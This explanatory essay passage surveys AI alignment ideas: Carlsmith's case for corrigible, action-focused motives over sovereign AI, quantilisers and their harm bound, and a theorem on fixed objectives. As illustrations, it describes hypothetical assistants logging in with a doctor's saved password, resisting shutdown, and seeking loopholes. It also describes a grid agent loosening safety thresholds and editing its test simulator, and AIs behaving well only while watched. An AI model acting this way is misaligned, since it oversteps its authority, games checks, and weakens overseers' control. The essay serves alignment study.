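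A reader of the essay objected that if adding powerful agents with different values always makes things worse for everyone else, then each person should prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, because they would have a larger share of the power. Few people do. The newcomers trade, invent things and make friends. This is a good reason to reject the idea that different values are harmful in themselves. It is a weaker reason to be reassured about AI, because each newcomer had roughly as much power as the people already there, and the reader accepts that the objection might not apply to AIs that banded together against humans.

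### Extending a concept to new cases

Even an assistant with limited power has to apply its values to cases its developers didn't foresee. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that this is a large part of what philosophers do. They start with confident judgements about familiar cases, look for a principle that fits them, try it on strange cases, and revise either the principle or the judgements. There may be no objectively correct way to do this. For example, people with the same moral beliefs might extend them to different conclusions about whether scientists may experiment on pigs, but they would still care which conclusion an AI acted on. Carlsmith therefore wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind people would endorse on reflection.

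Suppose two assistants both want to avoid manipulating the grandmother, who is deciding whether to move to a care home. One thinks manipulation means lies and threats, while the other thinks it means settling someone's decision for them.

| What an assistant might do | "Lies and threats" | "Settling the decision" |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a frightening diagnosis | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Threaten to cancel her daughter's visits | Manipulation | Manipulation |
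| Mention that the home has a garden | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Choose, from 1,000 true descriptions, one that it knows will make her agree | Acceptable | Manipulation |

No human carer can predict her reaction well enough for the last case to arise, so the two assistants would agree on every case from ordinary life. Asking the family might not settle the matter either, because the assistant may know that they will say yes to one wording of the question and no to another, and choosing the wording is what is in dispute. Carlsmith uses manipulation as his main example of a concept that AIs could extend with disastrous results, because they may soon be much better at predicting people than people are at predicting each other.

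An AI needs both the ability to do this kind of philosophy and the disposition to use it. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is optimistic about the ability, partly because philosophy needs no physical experiments and because AIs can presumably copy whatever gives people philosophical knowledge. Carlsmith also expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability, so he worries more about the disposition. Training it is hard because developers can't check ethical answers against results. They can test a weather forecast by waiting a day, but no measurement will show which of the two assistants is right about manipulation. Reflection can also lead an AI away from good behaviour, for example if an AI that values honesty thinks further and decides that honesty is a mistake.

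Carlsmith thinks AIs don't need to get all of philosophy right. People constantly disagree about whether some remark was dishonest, usually without much harm. An AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could still be honest wherever it matters. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. He therefore suggests first building AIs that avoid such obvious wrongs, then using them to work on the harder questions. This order makes sense for questions that can wait, such as how to govern other planets. But he admits that questions about manipulation probably can't wait, because the AIs that help with this research will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers.

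### Human faults as part of the target

A faithful copy of human values would include the bad ones. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. They think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. This matters less for a personal assistant that affects only its owner, which can reasonably follow the owner's preferences. A system that shapes humanity's future should not depend on anyone's whims.

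Dale and Saad also discuss a more general doubt about human values. If you learned that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia because you took a pill designed to make you believe it, the belief could still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that evolution similarly gave people certain values because those values helped their ancestors survive, not because they were correct. Favouring one's own group is a common example. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial, but a machine that reasons about values will come across them and may find them convincing.

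Training it to accept the good ones isn't simple. A machine that learned to discount loyalty to one's own species might also discount loyalty to friends and family. It might also hide its conclusions, like a child in a strict religious home who keeps her doubts to herself until she leaves. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the system does. This would limit the damage from any one mistaken view, though someone would still have to decide which views to include.

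Byrnes faces a similar choice. His target is human nature with spite removed and the love of truth strengthened, and he chooses those changes according to his own values.

Some faults may appear only in circumstances that no person has experienced. Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew as a partial counterexample to the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely, because he thinks Lee stayed "pretty sane and humble" through 30 years of great power. But Lee's power was not absolute, and he still lived among people who could disagree with him. A machine could have much less contact with people. Byrnes imagines AIs that think 100 times as fast as he does. One that spoke to people once a week would do almost two years' worth of thinking between conversations. Thousands of copies running together might also learn to seek approval from each other instead of from people.

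Even a computer copy of a human brain would have these problems. Byrnes expects such a copy to raise some of the same concerns about extreme power and new technology, because it would be just as far outside the conditions in which people learned to behave well. The family trusts the nurse partly because of her character and partly because they could dismiss her. A perfect copy of her mind would reproduce her character but not the family's ability to dismiss her.

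## Whether safety needs matching values

The family can live with a nurse who doesn't share all their values, because she does what they ask, within limits, and leaves if they dismiss her. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that developers should likewise aim for AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, whatever else they care about. He published the essay in November 2025, shortly before he was due to start a job at Anthropic. It is partly a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training will leave AI systems with alien drives and so lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith finds alien drives quite plausible but doubts they make catastrophe inevitable.

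### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Yudkowsky distinguishes two approaches to building a safe and powerful AI. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so they could let it reshape the universe without keeping any power to stop it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but accepts correction and doesn't take over.

Carlsmith grants that a sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right, because extreme optimisation would magnify any error. He also accepts that current training is probably too inaccurate for this. But he doesn't think anyone should try to build a sovereign. Even one with perfect values, which might produce a good future, would probably take control from people, because by its own standards it could run the world better than they do.

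A corrigible AI has to meet a lower standard, because it needs to behave well only in the situations it will actually face, at its actual level of ability. Developers can help by removing dangerous options. The AI may still want power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many strange drives will probably have at least one that it could always satisfy further with more resources. Carlsmith replies that such a drive is decisive only if the AI would risk or give up almost nothing by taking over.

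### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Carlsmith wants safety to rest mainly on motives that concern actions. For example, a person who refuses to lie asks whether what she is about to say is a lie. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number she tells, so she will be honest today even if that leads her to tell five lies tomorrow.

The difference matters when the daughter tells the household assistant to shut down for good. If the assistant's goal is to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime, and it expects to receive another 10,000, it has a strong reason to stay on. If its goal is only for its next action to follow the current instruction, it shuts down.

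Carlsmith suspects that small errors do less damage to motives of this kind. He compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible, much as Soares did with faces. An assistant that misjudges one action in 1,000 will almost always be right about a single action. But if it searches 10,000 actions for the most honest one, it will misjudge about ten, and one of those may get the top score. Honest people mostly do something more like recognising cats. They check that a remark is honest enough and then choose what to say on other grounds. Carlsmith adds that even the "most honest" action under a slightly wrong definition would probably be odd rather than a bid for world domination, since telling the truth doesn't usually require more power.

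Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful AIs will behave as if they were maximising one consistent utility function, because otherwise others could exploit them, as when someone with inconsistent preferences keeps paying to swap drinks. An agent that accepts five lies tomorrow to avoid one today doesn't behave this way. Carlsmith answers that such an agent can still have consistent preferences at every moment, and that the theorems behind the argument don't involve time. He also thinks that being exploitable in theory may do little harm, since people who want to succeed usually gain more from charisma and energy than from removing every inconsistency in their preferences.

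### An assistant with a saved password

On Friday evening the daughter asks the assistant to renew her mother's prescription. The surgery is closed until Monday, and her mother has enough pills to last until then. But her mother's doctor once used the family's computer, and the doctor's password is still saved on it. The assistant could log in as the doctor and renew the prescription tonight, though nobody has authorised this.

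The table gives invented scores for four possible assistants. Each assistant adds the score for its objection to the score for finishing tonight, then compares the total with the score for waiting.

| What the assistant cares about | Finishing tonight | Objection to using the login | Waiting until Monday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grandmother's health | 10 | −30 | 6 | Waits |
| An empty to-do list | 10 | −30 | 2 | Waits |
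| An empty to-do list, and it takes a saved password as permission | 10 | 0 | 2 | Logs in |
| The grandmother's health, above almost everything else | 40 | −30 | 6 | Logs in |

An empty to-do list would be a terrible goal for a sovereign, which could achieve it most reliably by eliminating the people who create tasks. The same goal does no harm in the second assistant, because its objection to using the login easily outweighs the 8 points it would gain. Even that objection could have a strange source, such as something like the disgust most people feel at using someone else's toothbrush.

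To refuse, an assistant has to recognise that the login is off limits, and its objection has to outweigh whatever it would gain. It also has to object to the action itself, because an assistant that wanted to minimise the total number of unauthorised logins might use this one to lock everybody else out. It doesn't need to love the grandmother, and the assistant that loves her most is one of the two that break in. The agents that broke into Hugging Face eight months after Carlsmith's essay also had an unauthorised way to pursue their task, and any objection they had did not stop them.

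Carlsmith's example of "schmonesty", a slightly odd version of honesty, also applies here. If an AI guided by honesty would be safe, one guided by schmonesty can be safe too, provided the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. This is a good answer to the view that any strangeness in an AI's values is fatal. But developers would still need reason to believe that the concepts agree in those situations, and Carlsmith concedes that strangeness makes this harder to predict.

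### Gaps in the prohibitions

People also want AI systems to achieve long-term goals, such as making money over the next ten years, and prohibitions get in the way. One of the two biggest problems Carlsmith sees is what alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. An agent barred from one harmful route looks for the most similar route that its prohibitions don't cover. For example, an assistant that won't use the doctor's password might talk a tired night nurse into approving the prescription.

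Suppose a task can be finished in 10,000 ways, 100 of them unauthorised, and an assistant has a 99% chance of recognising each unauthorised one. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If it picks at random from the plans it considers acceptable, it will almost never pick an unauthorised one, but if it always picks the fastest, it may well pick one, because breaking the rules often saves time.

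This weakens the comparison with recognising cats, because the search for a good plan is also a search for the assistant's mistakes. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that small errors in a concept are a serious problem if the concept has to restrain a separate drive towards some outcome. He is more hopeful about an AI that pursues outcomes only because it was instructed to. If its understanding of instructions failed in a strange situation, it might also pursue the outcome less strongly, becoming less useful but not dangerous.

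The other big problem is how much weight to give the prohibitions. An AI with an absolute ban on lying might become obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance that a statement would count as a lie, and two absolute bans could conflict. Carlsmith therefore thinks the weights should be finite, but an AI will seek power if they are too low and become too cautious to be useful if they are too high.

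### Good behaviour that may not last

An AI might also behave well in training only because it understands that developers are watching. Even an AI that isn't pretending could behave differently when it first has a real chance to seize power. Strange motives make both problems worse because people have less idea what to expect.

Carlsmith takes some comfort from existing systems. Chatbots have mostly behaved well in situations outside their training, and image classifiers recognise most new photographs, although adding a faint pattern to a photograph can make them misclassify it. When he wrote the essay, he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. The known misbehaviour mostly served familiar aims, such as completing a task. But he says an AI that might destroy the world has to be far more reliable than an image classifier.

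Carlsmith also questions whether the first dangerous situation has to be very different from training. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to go rogue, then test and retrain it at its new level before giving it important work. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work, so that it can't tell which tasks they will check. Both plans require them to recognise bad work, which gets harder as the AI becomes more capable than they are. Carlsmith hopes that other AIs can help with the checking.

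### Replies to Carlsmith

As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is a better near-term goal than sovereign AI, but they expect attempts to build corrigible AI to fail too. They argue that a superintelligence "would constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Yudkowsky has also said that their book doesn't rely heavily on the old claim that value is fragile, because he doesn't expect current methods to get an AI's values even close to human ones.

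A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay objected that a truly corrigible AI would not look for gaps in its prohibitions, whereas the AI Carlsmith describes has conflicting motives. The reader expects training to produce a strong drive towards results and only superficial prohibitions, and thinks it would be better to give the AI the single main aim of keeping the person it works for in control. An AI with roughly this aim might even want to correct its own remaining errors.

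That would remove the conflict between motives, but keeping someone in control is itself an outcome, so the AI's understanding of control matters. An assistant with a slightly wrong idea of control might decide that the daughter has more control when nobody else in the family can give instructions.

Other comments were about what developers will do. Companies are trying to build agents that act for people over longer and longer periods, so they may not produce AIs with only short-term aims. Even if careful developers build only corrigible AIs, somebody else might build an ambitious one.

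Carlsmith's conclusion is closer to his critics' than readers of his argument might expect. He writes that if smarter-than-human AIs have alien drives, relying on them to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous". He is optimistic mostly about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. He hopes these AIs will help researchers find a better method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

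### Quantilisers

People can also depend less on an AI's values by limiting how hard it searches for the best action. The quantiliser, Turner's example of a milder optimiser, comes from a paper by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises how it works:

1. Start with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as everything a competent carer might do, weighted by how likely she is to do it.
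2. Rank these actions by how useful the AI expects them to be.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and choose one of them at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If q is 0.01, the AI chooses from the top 1%. Each action it keeps becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. More generally, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If γ(a) is the original probability of action a, Q(a) is its probability under the quantiliser, and c(a) is the harm it does, which is never negative, then

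$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI acted like the carer. If the carer has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster and q is 0.01, the AI's chance is at most one in 10,000. The chance is that high only if every disastrous action is in the top 1% of the AI's ranking. If the ranking is unrelated to danger, the chance stays at one in a million.

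The limit applies no matter how wrong the AI's values are. A KL penalty doesn't offer the same protection. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a model could raise the chance of a bad answer from one in a million to one in 1,000 for almost no penalty. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 could raise that chance to at most one in 10,000.

*Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler method that works almost as well, in which the system draws, say, 100 actions from the trusted distribution and takes the best. The same limit applies, because a disastrous action would have to be among the 100. Taylor also proved that quantilising is the best strategy if people know nothing about the possible harm except that the trusted distribution keeps it low on average. A strategy that made any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution would break the guarantee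 if that action were the only harmful one. The most useful strategy that keeps the guarantee therefore raises the probability of the best actions to this limit and drops the rest.

### What the guarantee assumes and costs

The trusted distribution has to be safe, and the AI has to model it accurately. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, gives a reason to trust human behaviour here. People may forget to mention some failures when they describe what they want, but they shouldn't overlook the mistakes they often make. The guarantee is also useless unless disasters are rare to begin with. If the carer caused a disaster in 1% of cases, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 might cause one every time.

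The guarantee covers a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. An AI with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per decision would cause, on average, one disaster every 10,000 decisions. The risk can be much higher if a disaster takes several steps. Suppose one takes three unusual steps in a row, and the carer has a 1% chance of taking each. She would take all three once in a million times. But a quantiliser that chose each step separately from its top 1% could take all three every time. If it chose all three as one plan, its chance would be at most one in 10,000.

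A quantiliser might also get around its limits by handing the task to a maximiser. MIRI argues that this is unlikely if such a handoff would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. That argument was more reassuring in 2015 than it is now, because people now routinely delegate work to AI agents.

A quantiliser's limit on disastrous actions applies equally to brilliant ones. If the carer would come up with the ideal treatment plan once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 will choose it at most once in 10,000. Lowering q to one in a million would let it choose the ideal plan every time, but would also let it cause a disaster every time. Quantilisers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well better than problems nobody knows how to solve. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Cross and colleagues nevertheless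 cite it as an example of the kind of design their results support, because it limits optimisation instead of relying only on training before release.

### Fixed objectives and catastrophe

In March 2026, Marklund and colleagues mathematically supported part of Carlsmith's contrast between outcomes and actions. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how they came about, and deontological if it scores the actions themselves, as in training a system to imitate people. Their theorem about how much information designers must supply covers only consequentialist objectives.

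They illustrate the danger with the agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but they couldn't list every trick in advance.

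An incompetent agent would be much safer than a capable one with a random objective. A robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Suppose people would find one in every 100 possible outcomes acceptable, and a capable agent's objective contains no information about which ones. The outcome that objective ranks highest then has only a 1% chance of being acceptable, while an agent that does nothing at least leaves people with the world they have.

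The theorem depends on several assumptions besides the limits on generalisation described earlier:

- The designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and nobody changes it afterwards.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that scores highest.
- Which outcomes people value has nothing to do with which ones the agent can bring about.

The last assumption is doubtful, because people often learn to want things they have seen to be possible. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, including one based on human feedback or a written constitution. But developers usually stop training a system before they release it, and it may not keep maximising its training objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this but do not determine when such systems are safe.

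They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that pays a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving. If P₀ is the default, the agent chooses the mixture of policies P that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy reward}] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 it keeps to the default, and as λ grows it pursues the proxy harder. However little information designers can supply, there is some proxy and some value of λ above zero that give people more than the default would. This requires only that there are several equally good default policies to choose from in advance, and that some of them can turn out better than others.

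The result doesn't give designers a way to find the right λ, and setting it too high could be catastrophic. Choosing q for a quantiliser involves a similar guess. Marklund and colleagues therefore also suggest updating the objective as the agent works, so that people don't have to get it right at the start. This works only if the agent is corrigible, meaning that it lets people change its objective.
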